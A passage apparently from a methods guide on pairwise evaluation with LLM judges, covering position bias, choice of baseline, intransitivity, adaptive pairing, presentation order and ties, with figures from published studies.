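A judge that falls back on position when two options are close weakens the case for close pairs. Suppose the judge ignores the content on a share λ of pairs and always picks the same position on them. If the order is random and the designer records only the winner, each option wins half of these. The better option's overall chance of winning is then

P = λ/2 + (1 − λ)p

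and the information per verdict is

(1 − λ)² [p(1 − p)]² / [P(1 − P)]

Assume, purely for illustration, that λ is 80% at Δ = 0 and 10% at Δ = 2:

- At Δ = 0, P is 0.5, and the information is (0.2 × 0.25)² / 0.25 = 0.01.
- At Δ = 2, P is 0.84, and the information is (0.9 × 0.105)² / 0.133 = 0.067.

A verdict on the wider gap now provides almost seven times as much information as a verdict on equal options, whereas in the plain model it provided less than half as much. Widening the gap further does not help much, because at Δ = 4 even a judge that never ignored the content would provide only 0.018. The best gap for this judge is therefore moderate.

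The calculation treats the two rates as known and as constant for small changes in the gap. The designer has to estimate them, however, and they may not fall as the gap widens. In the study by Xiong and colleagues, accuracy generally rose with the difference in difficulty, but agreement between the two orders did not rise systematically. With a judge like this, the designer has less reason to avoid close pairs.

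### Comparing every option with a fixed baseline

Popular leaderboards save money by comparing every model with one baseline. For 22 models, this takes 21 pairs instead of 231. The comparisons form a star, so two non-baseline models are linked only through the baseline.

The shape of the network affects precision even when the number of verdicts stays the same. Suppose a designer has 900 independent verdicts for ten options of nearly equal strength, and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model without position bias:

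| Network | Verdicts per compared pair | Standard error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, each option against the next | 100 | 0.60 between the two ends |
| Star, each option against one baseline | 100 | 0.28 between two options other than the baseline |
| All 45 pairs | 20 | 0.20 between any two options |

Comparing all pairs doesn't have to take more questions than comparing each option with a baseline, because the designer can ask fewer questions per pair. The designer can still estimate the gaps between ordinary options more precisely than with a baseline.

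A very strong or very weak baseline makes the ranking less reliable because most comparisons are then between models far apart in quality. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used each of their 22 models in turn as the baseline and compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from all pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the Kendall correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.957 when the baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, and 0.818 when it was o3, the strongest model. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so the verdicts on those prompts couldn't help rank the other models.

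A prompt helps to separate two models only if they get different verdicts against the baseline. This happened 45% of the time with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3-mini, the most informative choice. If the better model comes out ahead on 55% of the prompts that separate the two, a designer needs 617 such prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That requires about 1,370 prompts in total with o3 or 1,010 with o3-mini, but the benchmark has only 750.

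However, comparing all pairs did not bring the ranking much closer to human opinion. With DeepSeek-V3, its correlation with human rankings was 0.495, compared with an average of 0.480 across the 22 baselines. A sensible baseline can therefore be adequate, especially with many prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a baseline of medium strength relative to the models being tested, which means a strong one if all the models are strong. A trial with ten prompts was enough to identify the worst baselines. For two or three models, they recommend comparing all pairs, since three models make only three pairs.

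### Intransitive verdicts and round-robin tournaments

Ranking models by comparing each with a baseline also assumes that verdicts are transitive, meaning that if A beats the baseline and the baseline beats B, A would beat B. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using 20 models on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged each pair of answers twice in each order. The researchers averaged the probabilities the judge gave to each answer and counted averages from 0.475 to 0.525 as ties.

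GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were intransitive on 4.0% of the instructions when the three models being compared were far apart in quality, and on 8.4% when they were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was between 21% and 23% in all conditions.

These rates overstate how often the judges contradicted themselves, because they include cases in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. Such a result need not be a contradiction if a tie only means that the judge detected no difference. When the researchers removed the band for ties, GPT-4 Turbo's rates fell to between 0.2% and 2.9%.

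Position bias accounts for most of the remaining intransitivity. For the three similar models, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the same answer in both orders on all three pairs for 217 instructions. Only one of these was intransitive, compared with 67 of the other 588. Asking the judge to reason before answering raised the number of fully consistent instructions to 301, but it also raised the number of intransitive cases from 68 to 153. A judge can therefore become more consistent across orders while becoming less transitive.

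Averaging over all instructions removed every cycle among the 20 models, but the choice of baseline still affected the ranking. Xu and colleagues used each model as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 lists. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in a given pair of lists.

A ranking can change with the baseline even if the judge's verdicts are transitive. Suppose a steady chatbot's answers all deserve 5 points, while an erratic one's deserve 9 points on four of ten questions and 1 point on the other six. Against a baseline whose answers all deserve 7, the steady chatbot never wins and the erratic one wins 40% of the time. Against a baseline whose answers all deserve 3, the steady chatbot always wins and the erratic one still wins 40% of the time. The two baselines give opposite rankings even though the judge has made no mistakes.

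Xu and colleagues recommend a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other, with a Bradley–Terry model to combine the results. They compared its ranking with the human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between anonymous chatbots. Their published correlations imply these numbers of model pairs in the wrong order, out of 190:

| Ranking method | Without length correction | With length correction |
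|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 35 | 17 |
| Round robin | 30 | 13 |

The round robin improved both rankings, but correcting for length made a much larger difference. The round robin used ten times as many comparisons as the baseline, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data.

SWIM, a tournament that uses fewer comparisons, places one new model at a time. The new model first meets a random opponent, and the Bradley–Terry model estimates its strength. Each further opponent is the one closest in estimated strength that it has not yet met. The number of opponents grows with the logarithm of the number of models already ranked, so the hundredth model needs 7 opponents instead of 99. SWIM's ranking agreed with the human ranking almost as well as the full tournament's did.

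A designer can also check the judge by counting how many triples of options form a cycle. In a forced-choice design, a judge that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples on average. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, show that randomly chosen pairs are enough to estimate the rate, because some triples will have all three of their pairs compared by chance. The 500 random pairs in the example with 50 options would contain about 1,300 such triples. A star design, which compares every option only with a fixed baseline, contains none and so can't reveal a cycle.

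A judge whose verdicts contain few cycles may still produce an unstable ranking, and neither few cycles nor stability establishes that a ranking is valid. Pokharel and colleagues asked three models to prioritise homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Llama's verdicts contained the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least from one run to the next.

Rates also vary widely between judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, reports transitivity violations of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) acknowledges that some cycles may reflect real trade-offs instead of mistakes. For example, if answer A is the most accurate, B the clearest and C the most concise, a judge that prefers whichever answer wins on two of the three criteria can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so that no single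 ranking describes its preferences.

### Adaptive pairing and inflated reliability

In comparative judgement, teachers decide which of two pieces of student work is better instead of marking each one, and a statistical model turns the verdicts into a scale. To reduce the number of comparisons, schools and examination boards have tried an adaptive version, which uses earlier verdicts to pair work that seems close in quality.

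Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes a trial in which 28 judges compared 357 design portfolios. The software paired portfolios at random in the first round, then paired those with equal scores, as in Swiss-system chess tournaments. After four rounds, it estimated the portfolios' strengths and chose pairs about 0.67 apart on the log-odds scale. At that gap, the better portfolio should win two times out of three, and a comparison still provides 90% of the maximum information. The judges made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of those possible, and the reported reliability was 0.95. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported 0.97 for 564 geography essays.

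These figures were too high. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability above 0.8 from random verdicts. A likely reason is that it pairs lucky winners with other lucky winners. The model adds up the apparent gaps between essays from the bottom of the ranking to the top, so luck alone can spread the scores widely. Later rounds mostly pair neighbours, so few comparisons between top and bottom essays are made that could expose the error. The reliability formula then counts the spread as real differences in quality.

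Adaptive pairing also inflated reliability with real essays. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, obtained a reliability of 0.97 with adaptive pairing. They then compared all pairs in a subset of the essays to measure how far the scale had stretched, and the corrected reliability was 0.82. A separate study without adaptive pairing gave 0.70, although its scale agreed slightly better with an examiner's marks. The researchers later revised the 0.82 to 0.84 and the 0.70 to 0.72.

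Repeating the comparisons with new judges is a better test of reliability. Kimbell describes a study in which two teams ranked the same essays for the International Baccalaureate. The reported reliability was 0.95, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64. In two similar mathematics studies, the reported reliability was about 0.9 and the rankings agreed more closely, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.87.

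The software's developers accepted the criticism and proposed a minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5 between paired items. They recommended trusting the reliability figure only after at least 15 rounds of judging with a gap of 1.5, or 12 rounds with a gap of 2.5. Bramley considered 1.5 sensible, but asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth the trouble compared with random pairs.

Adaptive pairing at a gap of 1.5 may be only modestly more informative than random pairing. Under the information formula, a verdict at that gap carries 0.149 units of information. Random pairs carry about 0.125 on average if strengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.9, the value Bramley thought realistic. The advantage is therefore at most about 20%, and the software can achieve it only once it has good estimates of the strengths. Adaptive pairing gains more when the options are spread more widely,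 because random pairing then wastes more verdicts on very distant pairs.

Newer methods for ranking language models try to keep the savings from choosing pairs adaptively while correcting for the effect of that selection on the results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) gives every pair a minimum chance of being chosen and more weight to verdicts on pairs that were unlikely to be chosen. A higher minimum makes the weighted results more stable but leaves less of the budget for the most useful pairs. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) chooses both models and prompts adaptively, and uses statistical tests designed for evidence that accumulates as comparisons continue.

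### Which gaps suit which purpose

The gaps below are rough guides on the log-odds scale, and a pilot run can show whether they suit a particular judge.

| Purpose | Mix of quality gaps | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Rank many items | Random pairs at the start, then mostly gaps of about 1 to 2, with some random pairs throughout | One connected network, with about 10–15 opponents per item to begin with |
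| Separate two leaders | Mostly direct comparisons between the two, however close they are | Many different questions, each judged in both orders; over 600 decided questions if the better one wins only 55% |
| Test a judge | Mostly gaps of 3 or more, with some close pairs to expose position bias | Gaps known from a source other than the judge, separate results for each size of gap, and some complete triples to reveal cycles |

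## Deciding which option is shown first

After choosing the pairs, a designer has to decide which option the judge sees first. The usual choices are to use one fixed order, randomize the order for each pair, or show every pair in both orders.

### What each schedule costs and can detect

| Schedule | Calls for 500 pairs | Effect of position bias on a system's win rate | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
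| Fixed order | 500 | Raises or lowers it by the full position effect | Usually nothing about position |
| Random order | 500 | Pulls it towards 50% | A preference for one position on average |
| Both orders | 1,000 | Pulls it towards 50% | The average preference, and each pair whose verdict changes with the order |

A fixed order often arises by accident, for example when a script always puts one system's answers first. If two systems have a quality gap of Δ = 1 and the judge has a position effect of δ = 2, the better system wins 95% of comparisons when its answers always come first and 27% when they always come second. Without position bias, it would win 73%.

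Collecting more verdicts in the same order does not solve the problem. *DIAL (2026)*, which proposes a correction for position bias, points out that the design of the comparisons determines whether an analyst can estimate the effect of order, δ. Suppose a benchmark always shows its baseline first. Adding 1 to δ and subtracting 1 from the baseline's strength leaves every predicted verdict unchanged, so the analyst cannot separate the two. The analyst can still rank the other models if δ is the same for all of them, but cannot tell which are better than the baseline.

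A random order costs no more and gives neither system an advantage on average. In the example, the better system would win about 61% of comparisons, which ranks the two systems correctly but understates the gap between them. In small evaluations, putting each system first in exactly half of the pairs is safer than tossing a coin for each pair. In about 12% of evaluations with 20 pairs, coin tosses would put one of the systems first at least 14 times.

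Randomising also lets the designer check whether one position wins more often than the other, but this takes many pairs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 17. The 95% interval for GPT-4.1-mini runs from about 41% to 74%, which includes GPT-4o-mini's 72%, although the paper treats the difference between the judges as important.

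Even a precise average can hide position bias, because reversals towards the first position cancel out reversals towards the second. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF (2026)* reports how often the answer in each position came top across 15,000 rankings of five answers. The rates ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%, compared with the 20% expected if position had no effect. The average effect was therefore small, but these rates do not show how many individual rankings depended on the order.

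The only way to tell whether the verdict on a particular pair depends on position is to have the AI judge that pair in both orders. This matters when people rely on individual verdicts, as when a developer uses them as training data or an employer uses one to choose between two applicants.

If the goal is only to estimate an average win rate, judging each question once in random order is often a better use of a limited budget than judging it in both orders. Suppose two systems are about equally good, new questions are easy to find, and each system gets half a win when the judge reverses its preference after the order is swapped. With 1,000 calls, judging 1,000 questions once in random order gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Judging 500 questions in both orders gives 1.9 points if the judge reverses on 30% of them. Using both orders is more precise only if the judge reverses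 on more than half of the pairs.

A designer can also randomize the order of every pair and repeat a random sample of pairs in the opposite order. If the judge reverses its preference on 30% of 200 repeated pairs, the 95% interval for its reversal rate is about 24% to 36%.

### How the favoured position changes

A judge's preference for the option shown first or second can change with the material, as GPT-5.4-mini's did between reading passages and student essays. An analyst therefore cannot measure the preference once and subtract its effect from later results.

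Zarei and colleagues found that the favoured position also changes with the layout of the prompt. In their forced-choice test with length-controlled news summaries, same-slot reversals made up 24% to 53% of pairs. The table gives their share of all pairs, by position and by whether the source article came before or after the two summaries.

| Judge | Article first: first position twice | Article first: second position twice | Summaries first: first position twice | Summaries first: second position twice |
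|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, which is the first summary when the article comes first and the second when the article comes last. The only exception was GPT-4o-mini with the article first. GPT-OSS-120b's preference with the article last was too small to distinguish from chance.

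DeepSeek-V3.1's position effect changed most between the two layouts. The formula that estimates δ from the two kinds of reversal gives about +2.0 with the article first and −0.6 with the summaries first. Using the effect measured in one layout to correct verdicts from the other would make the bias worse.

Closeness to the article may explain the pattern, but two layouts are not enough to establish this. A judge might instead use the first summary as a standard for the second when the article comes first, and give more weight to the summary it read most recently when the article comes last. Putting the article between the two summaries would help separate these explanations, because both summaries would then be next to it.

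Neither layout is best for every judge. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini reversed less often with the article first, and DeepSeek-V3.1 with the summaries first.

Small changes in wording can also affect position bias. When Zarei and colleagues added "Equal" to the permitted answers, GPT-4o-mini chose it in only 0.5% of verdicts with the summaries first, but its share of verdicts for the first position rose from 37.2% to 59.5%. Designers should therefore measure position bias with the exact prompt the evaluation will use.

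The quality of the options may also affect which position a judge favours. Yin and colleagues also had the three older models choose the better of two wall colours for a child's room. For both the colour and résumé tests, they sorted the options into four quality tiers and paired options from the same tier. They then repeated the colour test with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet. The table shows how often each model chose the first option at temperature 1.

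| Model | Options | Best tier | Second tier | Third tier | Worst tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | colours | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | colours | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | colours | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | colours | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | résumés | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | résumés | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
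| Llama 3 8B | résumés | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

Every model favoured the first position in the best tier and the second in the worst, but the models switched at different points. When the three older models chose among three options, they again tended to favour the first position among good options and later positions among poor ones. GPT-4o-mini usually chose the middle résumé in three of the four tiers.

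Each colour percentage is based on 100 answers about only one pair, and each résumé percentage on only four pairs, one for each profession. Yin and colleagues also selected pairs in which neither option won consistently, so the effects are probably larger than they would be on ordinary pairs. Still, the same pattern appeared in two unrelated tasks, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Position can affect a choice more than characteristics employers already watch for, such as gender. When choosing between a man and a woman, GPT-4o-mini chose the applicant in its favoured position about 93% of the time and the woman about 55% of the time.

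Yin and colleagues suggest treating the direction of the bias as a clue to quality, since a strong preference for the first position may mean that both options are good. This would be unreliable without testing on the same task. On second-tier résumés, GPT-4o-mini favoured the second position and Llama 3 8B favoured the first. Zarei and colleagues reversed DeepSeek-V3.1's preference just by moving the article.

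### Whether position bias only breaks ties

Researchers disagree about what a same-slot reversal means. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) interpret it as a sign of indifference. They surveyed the values of 23 models by asking them to choose between outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", so on this reading, a model that values both outcomes equally cannot say so and falls back on one letter. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B".

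The main example is a choice between a car and a sum of money. GPT-4o chose the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000 and the money in both orders when it was $10,000, so it clearly had preferences between them. Position decided its answer only at the intermediate sum, $3,000, where it answered "A" in both orders.

This result fits either indifference or a weak preference that position overrides. GPT-4o might value $3,000 slightly more than the car but give a small bonus to whatever appears under "A". Testing more amounts could help distinguish these explanations. Suppose GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders at $2,000 and again at $6,000. If it prefers $6,000 to $2,000, it cannot value both sums the same as the car, so position must have overridden a preference for at least one of them. Mazeika and colleagues report only three amounts, so the width of the range in which GPT-4o answers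 "A" in both orders is unknown.

They also found that averaging the two orders improved predictions of choices held back from the analysis. Their statistical model gives each outcome a value but has no term for position, so any position effect would harm its predictions until averaging removed it, whether indifference or bias caused the effect. The improvement supports using both orders, but it is weak evidence about why models reverse their choices.

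Later surveys have adopted the indifference reading. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to compare 144 teaching scenarios. The study ran each of the 10,296 possible pairs five times in each order and combined the ten answers into one preference. A pair on which GPT-5.1 always answered "A" therefore gets the same 50% as a pair on which it answered at random. Autenrieth reports that 99.78% of the sampled triples of preferences were transitive, but this figure does not measure how often order decided the answer. Comparing the five runs in one order with the five in the other would show that.

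Yin and colleagues argue that an option's position can override a model's real preference. They distinguish three cases by comparing the model's nearly fixed answers at temperature 0 with its more varied answers over many runs at temperature 1.

| Preference | Both orders at temperature 0 | Many runs in both orders at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | The model picks the same option | The same option wins more than half |
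| Fragile | The model picks the same position | One option wins more than half |
| Indifferent | The model picks the same position | Each option wins half |

A model has a fragile preference if, for example, it values option a at 5 and option b at 5.1 but adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0, the model picks a when a comes first (5.2 to 5.1) and b when b comes first (5.3 to 5). Across both orders, it appears indifferent even though it prefers b.

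Suppose temperature 1 adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's score. Option a then wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, and b wins 87.5% of the time when it does. Over both orders, b wins (37.5% + 87.5%)/2 = 62.5% of comparisons, which reveals the preference that was hidden at temperature 0.

Yin and colleagues looked for such preferences in real models by running 600 comparisons at temperature 1 for each of 12 colour pairs and 12 résumé pairs. One option won significantly more often in 8 of the colour pairs and 5 of the résumé pairs. Seven of these 13 results remained significant after a strict correction for 24 tests. Most of the preferences were weak, with the more popular option winning less than 60% of comparisons.

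In the Bradley–Terry model with a position term, a preference is fragile when its strength, Δ, is not zero but is smaller in size than the position effect, δ. Exact indifference (Δ = 0) is only one value in the range where order decides the outcome, so with enough runs almost every order-dependent pair would count as fragile. Whether fragile preferences exist therefore matters less than how strong a preference the position effect can override.

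The published figures for one colour pair allow a rough estimate of Δ and δ. At temperature 1, Claude 3 Haiku chose "Pale Linen" over "Oyster" in 64% of comparisons, and it chose whichever colour came second in about 80%. It must therefore have chosen Pale Linen about 94% of the time when it came second and 34% when it came first. These rates give Δ ≈ 1.0 in favour of Pale Linen and δ ≈ −1.7. Without the position effect, Pale Linen would win about 74% of comparisons, but at temperature 0 position bias overrides this sizeable preference, and Oyster wins nearly every time it comes second.

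Higher odds of choosing one colour at temperature 1 need not reflect a judgement about colours. The model answered with the colour's name, so it may simply have been more likely to write one name than the other. The method also requires many runs, about 200 for an 80% chance of detecting a preference of 60% to 40%.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention (2026)* provides some evidence that the order of answers can affect judges' verdicts even when they are allowed to declare a tie. In its control test, the judges always declared a tie between identical answers without citations, whichever copy came first. But order did affect their verdicts when only one answer displayed citations. The judges could have declared a tie there too, so the effect cannot be explained by their having to pick a winner between answers they considered equal. However, a judge may find it easier to recognise two exact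 copies as equal than two different answers of the same quality.

Breaking ties by position is harmless only if the designer balances the order of the options. Suppose a judge is indifferent on 30% of pairs and always picks the first option in those cases. If two systems split the other pairs evenly, the system always shown first wins 65% of comparisons.

### Judges that can name the flaw

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested much stronger models on pairs where one option is known to be worse. They used language models to reconstruct experiment plans from published machine learning papers and to produce a copy of each plan with one methodological flaw, such as an unfair comparison between two methods. The typical plan was about 1,050 words long, and the typical change affected 2% of the text. Judges saw each of the 1,858 pairs in both orders and had to choose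 the sounder plan.

The strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, chose the original in both orders on about 78–79% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the original in 66% of single comparisons, but in both orders on only 43% of pairs. Showing each pair once, in a random order, would have produced only the 66% figure, without revealing that the verdict depended on the order for nearly half of the pairs.

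The researchers tested whether judges that were right in only one order had guessed. They gave the judges' reasoning from that order to another model, Claude Opus 4.7, which checked whether the judge had identified the altered detail and correctly explained why it was a flaw.

| Judge | Right in only one order (share of all pairs) | Correctly explained the flaw when right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 92% |
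| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 86% |

Most of these judges could explain the flaw in one order but still chose the flawed plan in the other. One model called it a red flag that the tampered plan left certain failures out of a win rate, then praised the same omission when the plans were swapped. Order seems to have changed the assessment itself rather than just broken a tie, since an indifferent judge would have no reason to condemn a plan and then defend it. When a judge was right in only one order, it was often the one with the original plan first.

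The judges may have understood the flaws less well than their explanations suggest. The two plans were almost identical, so a judge that already leaned towards the first could find the altered detail in the second and then come up with an objection to it. The audit shows that the judge could state the flaw, but not that the flaw caused its choice.

Order also affected judges that reached the right answer both times. Several, especially the Claude Opus models, reported lower confidence and reasoned longer when the original came second. Ebadian and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suspect that reading the flawed plan first distorts how a model judges the original.

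The reversal rates are higher than they would be on an ordinary set of such pairs, because the researchers removed items that some models had solved in both orders. Based on human review, they also estimate that about 14% of the pairs lack a clear and consequential flaw. These pairs could explain some of the reversals by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they are too few to explain most of those by Opus 4.6.

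The study weakens the claim that position bias appears only when a judge is indifferent between the options, at least when one option is objectively better. Mazeika and colleagues studied values, which have no answer key, and indifference may be more common there.

On a harder subset, telling Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that one plan contained a flaw made them more accurate in both orders, and naming the type of flaw helped further. Scoring each plan separately means neither has to be shown first, but every tested model was 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate this way than when it compared the two plans once.

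### Order when many items share one prompt

Putting many items in one prompt saves money because the judge reads the instructions only once, but its verdict on one item can affect its verdict on the next. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, studied this with accept-or-reject ratings rather than pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each rated the same 30 research proposals 200 times, with all 30 in one prompt and in a new random order each time.

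Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Part of this 6.4-percentage-point gap would arise even if one verdict did not influence the next, because an accepted proposal is usually a good one and the proposals left to follow it are slightly weaker. With 30 proposals, this can explain at most 3.4 points of the gap.

Li and Ding also fitted a model that accounts for the quality of each proposal:

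log-odds of acceptance = quality + β × previous verdict + first-item effect + prompt effect

The previous verdict is coded as 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. The first-item effect applies only to the first proposal, and the prompt effect allows the judge to be stricter in some runs than in others. The estimate of β, the coefficient on the previous verdict, was negative for all three judges, so accepting one proposal made the next acceptance less likely. In a version that also included verdicts from further back, β for Claude Haiku 4.5 was −1.06. All else equal, a proposal with a 70% chance of acceptance after a rejection would then have a 45% chance after an acceptance. Verdicts up to three items back also affected GPT-5.4-mini and Claude.

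The order of other lists in a prompt can matter too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise? (2026)* found that judges favour scores at particular positions in a list of scoring options, with some models favouring the first and others the last. When a judge scored several criteria in one prompt, changing the order of the criteria also changed the scores.

Li and Ding did not test pairs, but a judge's earlier answers could influence its later ones in a similar way when it answers 20 comparisons in one prompt. Judging each pair in a separate conversation prevents this but requires repeating the instructions each time.

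If the items have to share a prompt, a Williams design can balance the order. Each item appears equally often in every position and directly follows every other item equally often. Four items need four sequences:

| Prompt | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Item B, for example, appears once in each position. It comes first in the second prompt, and follows A in the first, D in the third and C in the fourth. The designer builds each new row of the table by replacing every letter in the row above with the next letter of the alphabet, except that D becomes A.

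Rotating the items through ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC would also put each item in every position once. But B would come immediately after A in three of the four prompts and never immediately after C or D. If A were a strong item that the judge usually accepted, B would be at a disadvantage.

With two items, the Williams design consists of the orders AB and BA, which is ordinary counterbalancing. A Williams design exists for every even number of items and needs as many prompts as items. Li and Ding assign the items to the letters at random, and do so again for each new set of prompts.

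The Williams design has a small benefit. In simulations with six items and a judge modelled on Claude Haiku 4.5, it identified the best item 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points more often than random order did. It did not help with a judge modelled on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Li and Ding expect the advantage to shrink as the number of items grows. The design also balances only which item comes immediately before each one, although two of their judges responded to earlier items too.

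Balancing the order does not make every average comparable either. In another simulation, Li and Ding compared two groups of 15 items with the same average quality on the log-odds scale but much more variation in one group. With random order, a test of the average acceptance rates wrongly found a difference in 18% of simulations with 30 prompts and 55% with 150. Better ordering cannot remove this error because its main cause is the curved relation between log-odds and acceptance rates. Fitting the model and comparing the groups on the log-odds scale kept the false alarm rate close to the intended 5% when there were enough prompts. An analyst who only wants to know which group the judge accepts more often can use the acceptance rates directly.

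## Allowing ties and degrees of preference

Counterbalancing stops position from favouring either option on average, but it doesn't show whether the judge detected a difference between them. Under forced choice, a judge that detects no difference must still pick a winner, and may do so based on position or length. The method for picking the best of several solutions in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) allows "no preference" because two solutions can be equally right or equally wrong, and forcing a choice between them would add noise.

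Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that forced choices alone cannot show how often options were really tied. Suppose a judge picks option i in 60 of 100 forced choices. It may have preferred i 60 times and j 40 times, or it may have preferred i 20 times, never preferred j, and broken 80 ties by chance, half of which went to i.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated 1,000 comparisons, about a fifth of them designed to be near-ties. When the simulated raters could report ties, the model's estimate of the tie rate approached the true value. When the researchers turned every tie into a random win, the estimate stayed about 10 percentage points too low, no matter how many comparisons they added.

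An "equal" option avoids this loss, but the judge then has to decide how small a difference counts as a tie, so the tie rate depends on the judge as well as the pairs. When Zarei and colleagues added "Equal" to their test with news summaries, GPT-5-mini chose it in 26% of verdicts with the article first, while DeepSeek-V3.1 practically never chose it for the same summaries. The rate also varies with a model's settings. In single runs on a subset of the pairs, GPT-OSS-120b answered "Equal" 12.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 2.3% at high effort.

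With a graded scale, the judge rates how much better one option is, as in the seven-step comparisons in Okada and colleagues' personality test. The scale can include a neutral midpoint or omit it to make the judge favor one option.

### Unstable winners between answers with similar scores

*The Coin Flip Judge?* examined how meaningful a pairwise winner is when the judge scores the two answers almost equally. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. They also scored each answer separately 50 times, on a scale from 1 to 10. One answer came from GPT-4o-mini and the other from GPT-4o, and the pairs were deliberately close, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4.

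| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between the two answers' mean scores | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Runs that disagreed with the most common verdict, on average | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Questions on which more than 20% of runs disagreed | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Questions on which all runs agreed | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |

The instability was concentrated in about half of the questions. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 runs to reach 95%. At temperature 0, the share of runs that differed from the majority fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

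The paper concludes that forced choice turns weak or non-existent differences into winners, but both prompts printed in the paper allowed the answer "tie". That was GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict on three questions and GPT-4o-mini's on none. The study is therefore better evidence that judges name winners between close answers even when they are allowed to call a tie.

It also doesn't show that there were no differences. The significance test checked whether one model's answers scored higher across all the questions. If GPT-4o's answer is better on half of the questions and worse on the other half, the test can show no overall difference even though every pair has a better answer. On a single question, the scores for one answer varied with a standard deviation of about 0.6. With 50 scores per answer, the standard error of a difference is about 0.12, so a difference of 0.36 could well be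 real. The scores were also so close to the maximum of 10 that there was little room for a larger difference.

The study is small, and its two judges are small, older models from one company. The order of the answers varied between runs, which may have caused some of the changes. The paper also uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for GPT-4o-mini's answer. It acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini's apparent preference for the first position may therefore partly be a preference for its own writing.

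### Tied scores between answers that differ

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found the opposite problem, too many ties. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, one answer at a time, so that a program could pick the best. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. Only 16% tied in the reference scores supplied with the dataset.

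The study measures how much these ties hurt the judge's picks using recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random picking that the judge achieves. Suppose one answer has a value of 0.9 and another 0.7. Random picking averages 0.8 and perfect picking gives 0.9, so a judge whose picks average 0.82 has a recovery of 20%. With four answers per prompt, GPT-5 had a recovery of 21.0% when it scored each answer separately.

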